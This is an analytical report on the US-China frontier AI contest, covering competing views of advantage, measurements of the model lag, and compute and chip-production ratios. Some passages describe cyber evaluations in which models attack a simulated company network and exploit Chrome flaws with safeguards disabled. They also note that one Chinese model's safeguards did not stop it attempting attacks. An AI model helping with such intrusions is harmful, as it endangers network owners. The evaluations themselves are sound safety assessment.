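# Will America's lead in frontier AI last, and what should count as geopolitical advantage?

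## What it means to lead in AI, and three views of why it matters

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of national strength. American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind of software behind chatbots and coding assistants. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are some months behind and give many of their models away, while their government pushes to get AI into factories, hospitals and public offices. Officials and analysts disagree about how long the American lead will last, and at least as much about what it is worth.

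The United States has far more computing power and private investment for AI than China. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's new computing power for AI since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a higher ratio of about sixteen to one. Private investors put over twenty times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though that count leaves out Chinese state funds. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine. The American advantage in chips and money has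 so far come with a lead of less than a year, and whether that is a lot depends on what the lead is for.

A state has a geopolitical advantage when it can get an outcome that another state resists. It may do so by force or the threat of force, by outproducing and outspending its rival, or because others depend on something it can withhold. The United States and China already depend on each other in this way. Washington can slow Chinese AI companies because they want American chips, but China dominates the supply of critical minerals. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study by JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre, describes a United States reluctant to retaliate against a country whose inputs it needs. Topping every ranking of AI models would bring a country prestige, but might give it no more hold over its rivals than before. Similarly, subscription revenue enriches a company's owners, but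 it gives Washington an advantage over Beijing only if the money, or customers' reliance on the product, becomes something Beijing has to take into account.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. *Lead time* is how many months earlier the leader reached the capability that the follower has now.

Developers *train* a model by running huge quantities of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer requests. Training, inference and the experiments researchers run to find better methods all use *compute*, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Better methods get more out of the same chips, so analysts also use the term *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied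 by the gains from better algorithms. A laboratory with half its rival's chips but algorithms twice as efficient has the same effective compute. A country short of chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving users of its current one.

Most leading American models are closed, so customers pay to send requests to the company's servers. Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight* (often called "open-source"), meaning anyone may download, run and adapt their trained parameters. Users of open-weight models can keep their data on their own machines and can also remove the developer's safeguards.

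*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all documented large distillation campaigns, run through networks of accounts that obscured their origin. But Chan argues in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that distillation improves a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses a wider term, "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, as well as the use of methods that others have already proved, cheaper versions of the same training material, published hints and stolen secrets.

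*Export controls* are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or related technology abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. Chips are one layer of the *AI stack*: energy, chips, data centres, models, applications and devices. A country that is strong in one layer can still be vulnerable in another.

### Three views of where advantage comes from

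The *frontier view* holds that advantage goes mainly to the country with the most capable models. Its fullest recent statement is *2028* (2026), a policy essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic argues that an early lead compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help to build their successors. It adds that the state with jurisdiction over the leading laboratory gets first use of each new capability. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. The company says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. Anthropic expects armed forces to field such capabilities in weeks, and it wants the United States and its allies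 to have a lead of 12 to 24 months. It has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells frontier models and the measures it asks for (tighter chip controls, action against distillation) would hold back its competitors.

Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis who spent 35 years in the technology business between the US and China, holds the *deployment view*: advantage goes mainly to the country that uses AI most widely and productively. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that rivals match a new model within months and sell something close to it at about a tenth of the price. Capable models therefore become a cheap commodity, and a country's advantage depends on how much its factories, clinics and armies get out of them. Graylin cites reports that the US military planned recent operations in Iran with a model 20 months old because certifying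 newer ones took too long. If those reports are right, a lead of a few months in the laboratory did not help the military plan those operations.

According to Chan, Chinese policymakers take a similar view. They treat AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that, like electricity, serves most sectors and keeps improving. Such a technology matters through its *diffusion*, or spread from inventors to ordinary firms, agencies and households, which the state programme AI Plus is meant to speed up. The policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

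The *market view* is that advantage goes mainly to the country whose AI other countries build on. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, expressed this view in a line quoted in Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The argument is that a government or company becomes dependent when it builds its services on one country's chips, cloud and models, because leaving is expensive. The supplier earns revenue to pay for the next generation, gains influence over technical standards, and can threaten to withhold upgrades or access. The argument is weakest for open-weight models, since nobody can cut off a model the user has already downloaded.

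These views lead to opposite policies on chip exports. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200, then its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China. On the market view, this makes sense because the sales bring in revenue and keep Chinese developers on American technology. Anthropic considers access to American chips the main thing Chinese labs lack, and wants export controls tightened.

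### Why most authors hold more than one view

According to JPMorganChase, the American government is betting that the best models will bring a strategic advantage that nobody can challenge, so money and policy go to advanced chips, leading laboratories and data centres. JPMorganChase says the Chinese government is betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more in the end, which favours cheap "good enough" models, rapid use at home and exports of Chinese technology to the developing world.

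This is a fair summary of emphasis, but neither government has committed to a single view. The bank itself reports that the Biden administration leaned towards denying technology to China because it thought that AGI was possible and that being second to it would be irreversible, whereas the Trump administration gives more weight to commercial leadership abroad. American strategy therefore includes much of the market view. China also seems to care about the frontier. A 2017 national plan aims to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of reaching AGI, and Chan compares the state's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project.

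Private authors mix the views too, and their schemes overlap a good deal. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability through the economic upheaval that AI may bring). Colin Kahl of Stanford University and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation count five races, and JPMorganChase lists seven "dimensions".

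| | Most capable models | Use at home | Use abroad | Other elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intelligence, "the most important" front | Domestic adoption | Global distribution | Resilience |
| Kahl and Mitre | Race to innovate | Races to integrate AI into the economy and into national security agencies | Race to shape the global AI ecosystem | A "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should avoid |
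| JPMorganChase | Hardware; models and software | Socioeconomics; military and security | Market share and standards, under other headings | Policy, finance, energy |

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much weight to give each front. Anthropic ranks intelligence first partly because it thinks better models drive adoption and foreign sales, which would make two of the other fronts depend on the one where the company itself competes. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply around the world. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in innovation and a far more precarious position on the other fronts, and they warn that it could win at the frontier and lose the broader contest. Sacks does not hold just one view either. 80,000 Hours also quotes him saying that the United States is only six to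 nine months ahead and that "every month counts", which is the frontier view in its most urgent form.

JPMorganChase concludes that the American lead is real but narrower and more fragile than most people assume, and that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. It bases this on a qualitative judgement of each area. A reader who thinks the best models decide everything could accept the whole scorecard without being very worried. The three views differ on how much each row should count, which a scorecard cannot settle.

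### Is it a race?

The White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Critics of the race metaphor have disputed that AI competition has a finish line, a single winner, or competitors who share the same goal.

Few authors defend the idea that the AI race has a finish line, at least when they choose their words carefully. Anthropic warns that "race" wrongly suggests a point after which one side has won for good, though it writes of "a race for compute" a few paragraphs later. Kahl argues at greater length in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that the competition is splitting into separate contests over models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology and standards the world uses, and over AI in robots, vehicles and factories. A lead in one does not automatically carry over to another. Kahl therefore expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which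 American firms stay ahead in the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology abroad and build AI into machines.

Graylin separates four types of competition. In a simple race, the first to reach a benchmark wins. An arms race depends on secrecy and on denying things to the other side. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners. A platform race never ends, and its outcome depends on how many people build on each ecosystem. He thinks the United States is investing in the first two types and China increasingly in the others. The distinction is useful because the right policy depends on the type of race. Refusing to sell chips to a rival makes sense in an arms race but much less sense in a platform race, where the rival is also a customer. But Graylin assumes that a lead at the frontier confers no lasting advantage, which holders of the frontier view dispute.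 He also puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, less than half of Epoch AI's average.

The history of nuclear weapons does not settle the question either. Graylin points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. The Lowy Institute quotes the writer Dan Wang, who likewise doubts that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He prefers to speak of "winning the AI future". The institute replies that nuclear weapons did revolutionize military affairs. A technology can change the balance of power without giving anyone a permanent victory. The nuclear monopoly also lasted several times as long as the present lead in AI.

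It is also disputed whether both countries are racing. American leaders speak of AI as a race. A congressional advisory commission recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find no matching conduct by China, at least in public. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that US-associated actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They add that the United States has not consistently acted like a country in such a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further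 and argue that the race is not worth running at all.

There are decent replies to this. Some Chinese companies do say that they are pursuing AGI, and a government's public statements are weak evidence of its plans. Rendall and colleagues themselves allow that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted. More importantly, intentions matter less than the critics suggest. A model that can break into power grids is equally dangerous whether the government that has it wanted it for industrial policy or to win a race. If Chinese laboratories keep reaching each capability some months after American ones, the lead matters during those months, whatever Beijing calls its goal. "Race" is therefore a tolerable word for the measurable gap between the two countries' models, but it describes the competition as a whole poorly.

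The choice of word matters for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly so that it could slow down, because a healthy lead could be "cashed in" for extra work on keeping very powerful systems under control. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would watch its rival approach superintelligence without attacking, and that the American government would use the lead for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow their own development only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian describes a visit to Washington where several people said the country needed a larger lead before it could feel comfortable slowing down. Qian reports that nobody had a clear answer when asked how large.

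## How far American models are ahead of Chinese ones

In late 2026, the best Chinese models do about as well on broad sets of tests as the best American models did six or seven months earlier. Published estimates of the gap vary far more widely. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites the Stanford AI Index finding that the gap has "effectively closed", whereas US government testers measured a gap of eight months in the spring. Some of the variation is real, since a strong new Chinese release can narrow the gap for a few weeks, but most of it comes from how each publisher summarized test scores as a headline claim.

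### Why the percentages are so small

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with a rating of 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference at 2.7%.

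A percentage gap means very little on Arena's scale. As with chess ratings, only the differences between ratings matter, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Claude's 39-point lead over the ByteDance model gives it a chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, of winning a vote between them. The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, a rating that depends on an arbitrary starting number. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, Claude would still win 56% of the votes, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The Next Web also contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those were differences in scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so the comparison can't show how fast China has caught up.

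The 56% suggests that many people chatting with the two models would have little reason to prefer the American one. But few people set long or difficult tasks when comparing two answers on a website, so the figure is much weaker evidence of how the models compare on those.

The other widely quoted percentage comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which uses the LiveBench benchmark. Mint reported that in October 2026 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's model, and that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, the smallest yet. The gap was 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, led with the 3% figure a few days later in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

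LiveBench does have a natural zero, but also a ceiling. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so the Chinese model made about 14% more errors. If the same 2.3 points had separated models scoring 50.0 and 52.3, the headline gap would have been 4.4%, but the lower-scoring one would have made only 5% more errors. As both countries' models approach full marks, the headline percentage shrinks even if the difference in points stays the same. Some of the fall since May may well be real progress, but we can't tell how much from the percentages. DeepSeek's model also ranked sixth, and only three of the fifteen ranked models were Chinese.

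A third index shows how much the percentage gap depends on the test. Ahmed reports that in late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which is 28% lower. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka compared the same two models on 3 December using an older version of the company's tests, which he keeps fixed so that scores from different dates are comparable. Claude scored 368 and Kimi scored 337, which is 8% lower.

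### Turning scores into months

Lead time avoids this problem, because a month is the same length on every test. The result still depends on some choices about counting.

Epoch AI has done the most work on measuring this gap. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model then available and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time since that date. It has averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

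We can also use the index to convert the gap from months back into capability. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and earlier estimates were closer to 15. 80,000 Hours puts the current gap at 6.5 months, which is about 8 points at those rates. That is also roughly how much GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5, so a customer who switched from the best American model to the best Chinese one would lose about that much capability.

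A separate Epoch AI study compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to late May 2026, and its estimate of the lag depended on how it defined catching up. The average gap was 8 points, or just under seven months at 14 points a year, but the headline lag was four months. Epoch AI had re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. An open model that was probably worse could therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

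Epoch AI compares its early 2026 estimate for open models, a lag of four months, with its October 2025 study, which found an average lag of three months. By that comparison, the gap between open and closed models had, if anything, grown slightly. The difference between "seven months" for 2023–2025 and "four months" for early 2026 therefore doesn't show that China gained three months.

The gap is also hard to measure in months because scores rise in jumps as new models come out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). That puts Kimi more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5, or five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's releases and measure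 the distance between the lines, which seems sensible if there are enough releases to fit.

The lag also grows every day until the next release. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the same Chinese model, still the best open one, was 93 days behind. Raschka measures most open models on the day they are released, when the lag is smallest, and finds lags of roughly two to six months. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the days between releases, which tends to give a larger number.

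### One model, six answers

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups tested it within weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which also quotes Z.ai's own claim about the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reported its cyber results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The blogger yaroslavvb converted Artificial Analysis scores into an estimate of the lag in months in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

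| Who measured | What they tested | GLM-5.2 was about level with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Cyber, software, science and mathematics | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
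| UK AISI | A long simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

Every row covers the same model. The developer reports the smallest lag, based on public coding tests. CAISI also ran its own software test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The test is unpublished, so nobody can train on it. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even Claude Opus 4.6.

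DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as American models two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it in April on nine benchmarks, some private, and put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it committed to its tests before seeing any results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch AI likewise says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

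Public tests that are too easy also hide differences between models, and should no longer be used to measure a lead. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on PortBench DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On one mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. A special prompt supplied by Z.ai changed mathematics scores by 5 to 10%, more than most of the differences between American and Chinese models.

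CAISI accounts for differences in task difficulty with item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two. Solving a task that nearly every model solves is therefore weak evidence of ability. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly fourteen times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. This gap is much larger than the one on Arena, where the American model won 56% of votes, although both comparisons are between a leading American model and a leading Chinese one from the same spring.

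Sources disagree most about coding. *Prediction*, by the company Doubleword, found that open models lagged by just under five months on average across 18 benchmarks but by only a month or two in coding. According to ChinaTalk, too, China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software largely on its own. PortBench suggests the opposite. The most likely explanation is that Chinese companies have concentrated on coding and improved at it, though by less than the public scores suggest.

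### Cyber tests and Kimi K3

Cyber tests get a lot of attention because a model that can break into computer networks is a security problem. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's main result is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

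This range covers only open-weight models, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also makes DeepSeek V4 Pro look stronger than it is, because that model did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when it came out. GLM-5.2 matched American models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever seen. Its result therefore cannot show how quickly Chinese models will match those two.

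*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after Moonshot released the model on 16 July, gives an early indication of the gap. In an attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

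The agencies also used ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The Decoder thought these results fitted the earlier range of four to seven months. The two agencies gave no figure in months. CAISI's score of 41% for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench earlier in July allows a rough check. GPT-5.5 was then nearly three months old, so Kimi K3 was probably at least that far behind. The evidence is thin, though. The agencies called their assessment preliminary and estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting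 off alarms carried no penalty.

They also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers cannot switch these safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal choosing between a Chinese model he can download and an American one that may refuse to help, the gap is therefore smaller in practice than the measured one.

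### Budgets and prices

Testers limit how long a model may work on a task, usually by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. CAISI and UK AISI set the same limits for every model, which is fair for comparing what models can do with a given amount of work but ignores price. At list prices, a 100-million-token run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Claude run.

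Repeated attempts would not always help, since a model may get stuck at the same step every time. But where the answer is easy to check, a weaker model with many attempts could match a stronger one with few, and a test with equal token limits would not show this. Separately, UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Chinese models are far cheaper than America's flagships, but much of the price difference disappears when models of similar ability are compared. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model cost between 53% less and 41% more.

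### Models that the public cannot use

Nearly all these estimates are based on when companies release their models. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it immediately, the published gap is four months, but the real gap between the companies is seven.

Epoch AI acknowledges that leading American companies do not always release their best models. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep theirs in house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, but adjusting the lead upward seems right.

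Release dates could become even more misleading. If American companies started holding models back longer for safety testing, the gap between release dates would shrink at first, even if neither country's laboratories had sped up or slowed down. People could mistake that for Chinese progress.

Another mistake is to treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and America. Epoch AI finds the two gaps similar, because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and American companies also release open ones. Raschka's list of open models includes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind at release. As long as the best open model is Chinese, China's lag can be no longer than that of open models, and it may be shorter if a closed Chinese model is better. In spring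 2026 this made no difference, because the open Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

### Is the gap shrinking, and which figure should one use?

The American lead over Chinese models in Artificial Analysis' scores grew from 6 points in April 2026 to 18 by late November, but changes to the tests may explain part of the increase. In April, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the best open models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. The company then changed its tests and added some on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. Ahmed says that Western models also improved, and the causes can't be separated from the two scores alone. Raschka's version keeps the tests constant, but it can't measure improvement on anything added since.

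The broader measures show different trends. By yaroslavvb's calculation, the lag for open models fell from nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, to between two and three and a half by mid-2026, but Doubleword's average is almost flat. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 two months later, which could just reflect which model happened to come out. Later in the year, according to Ahmed, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM 5.3, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. In September, Mozilla estimated that open models were three to six months behind. The "nine months" in the headline of Ahmed's article is a forecast of what might happen if China loses access to chips and distillation, not a measured lag. The gap has narrowed most clearly in cyber and in coding, where Doubleword's lag for open models has fallen from 15 months to one or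 two. But UK AISI's cyber results end before Chinese companies had released rivals to the April models. Qian observes that commentators keep describing China as catching up while evaluations keep putting it months behind.

American models lead Chinese ones by six to eight months on broad tests with private questions. That lead, plus some allowance for unreleased models, is a sensible starting point for predicting which country's laboratories will reach a new capability first. This estimate matters most to the frontier view. Epoch AI's index is better for tracking the gap over the years, as long as the figures compared use the same counting rule.

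People who defend computer networks are concerned with how soon anyone will be able to download a model that can do what only a few American companies' models can do today. UK AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is their best available guide, and they should probably plan for the lower end. A business choosing a chatbot can learn more from Arena votes and the cost of each completed task, and may find the American lead makes no difference for many everyday uses. The LiveBench percentage isn't suited to any of these purposes.

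## How large the American compute advantage is, and how it becomes a lead

The United States has a far bigger lead in compute than in models. Published figures for the compute advantage range from about 5:1 to about 50:1. Nearly all of them can be correct at once because they measure different things.

### What the ratios count

Analysts usually count AI chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that began shipping in 2022) that would do as many calculations per second. Nvidia's newest chips each count as several, and most Chinese chips count as less than one. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at 15 million in January 2026, and Stanford HAI later put it at 17.1 million.

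The ratio of about seven to one comes from Epoch AI's estimate of where new AI compute ended up, by country, including Chinese-made chips. According to Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter that relays the yearly figures behind the estimate, they cover January 2022 to June 2026 and put China's share at just under 10%. The American share rose from 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip was a little over half as powerful as the world average.

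An older count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), added up the performance of 500 known systems and found about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. The count includes only systems that researchers could find. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI data of the same kind, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China reveals so little about its computing infrastructure.

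The company using an AI chip may not own it or be based in the country where it sits. A Chinese company may rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but they rent much of it out, and most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at that time, or roughly 1.5 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Its estimates for China imply a total of about 2 million, a third of them smuggled. OpenAI alone may therefore have had access to about as much compute as all of China.

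The ratio of sixteen to one comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight chip controls. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours presents it as the ratio between the two countries, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data. It is plausible as a ratio between laboratories. If the leading American developers used 40% of the world's AI compute, their Chinese rivals would have 2.5%, equal to about a quarter of the compute in China.

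Comparisons of single companies or sites give intermediate figures. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

| What the ratio compares | Source | US advantage |
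|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers by location, early 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 5 to 1 |
| Destination of new AI compute, 2022 to mid-2026 | Epoch AI | Just over 7 to 1 |
| Anthropic's compute spending against MiniMax and Zhipu, 2025 | Epoch AI | Over 10 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger | Epoch AI | 14 to 1 |
| Compute available to the top laboratories | IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk | 16 to 1 |
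| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | Epoch AI | About 26 to 1 |
| AI compute that each country makes | 80,000 Hours | About 50 to 1 |

The ratio between laboratories is the best one for predicting which country's laboratories will reach a new capability first. The national ratio is better for estimating how much AI each country can run. The production ratios matter if China has to get by without American chips, and they are by far the worst for China.

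### What China can make itself

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's share would be below 4%, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

The fifty-to-one figure is higher mainly because Nvidia isn't the only American supplier. Google designs its own AI chips with Broadcom, which shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year. This production is only loosely "American", since the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of these chips.

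Huawei's output is low partly because China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, has to use older machines and print each fine pattern in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030, and expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage in density until then.

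Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, makes this worse. A defect can ruin a *die*, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Huawei's best chip of 2025 had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei depends more on SMIC and has cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, but they leave each chip with less silicon for computing.

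Memory is the tightest constraint for now. AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it working. Chinese companies bought over 10 million stacks before the United States banned sales to China in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips this year. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026, only about 240,000 have Chinese-made HBM. Half use slower memory, which works well enough for reading a user's prompt but less well for writing the answer. The remaining 510,000 or so depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in.

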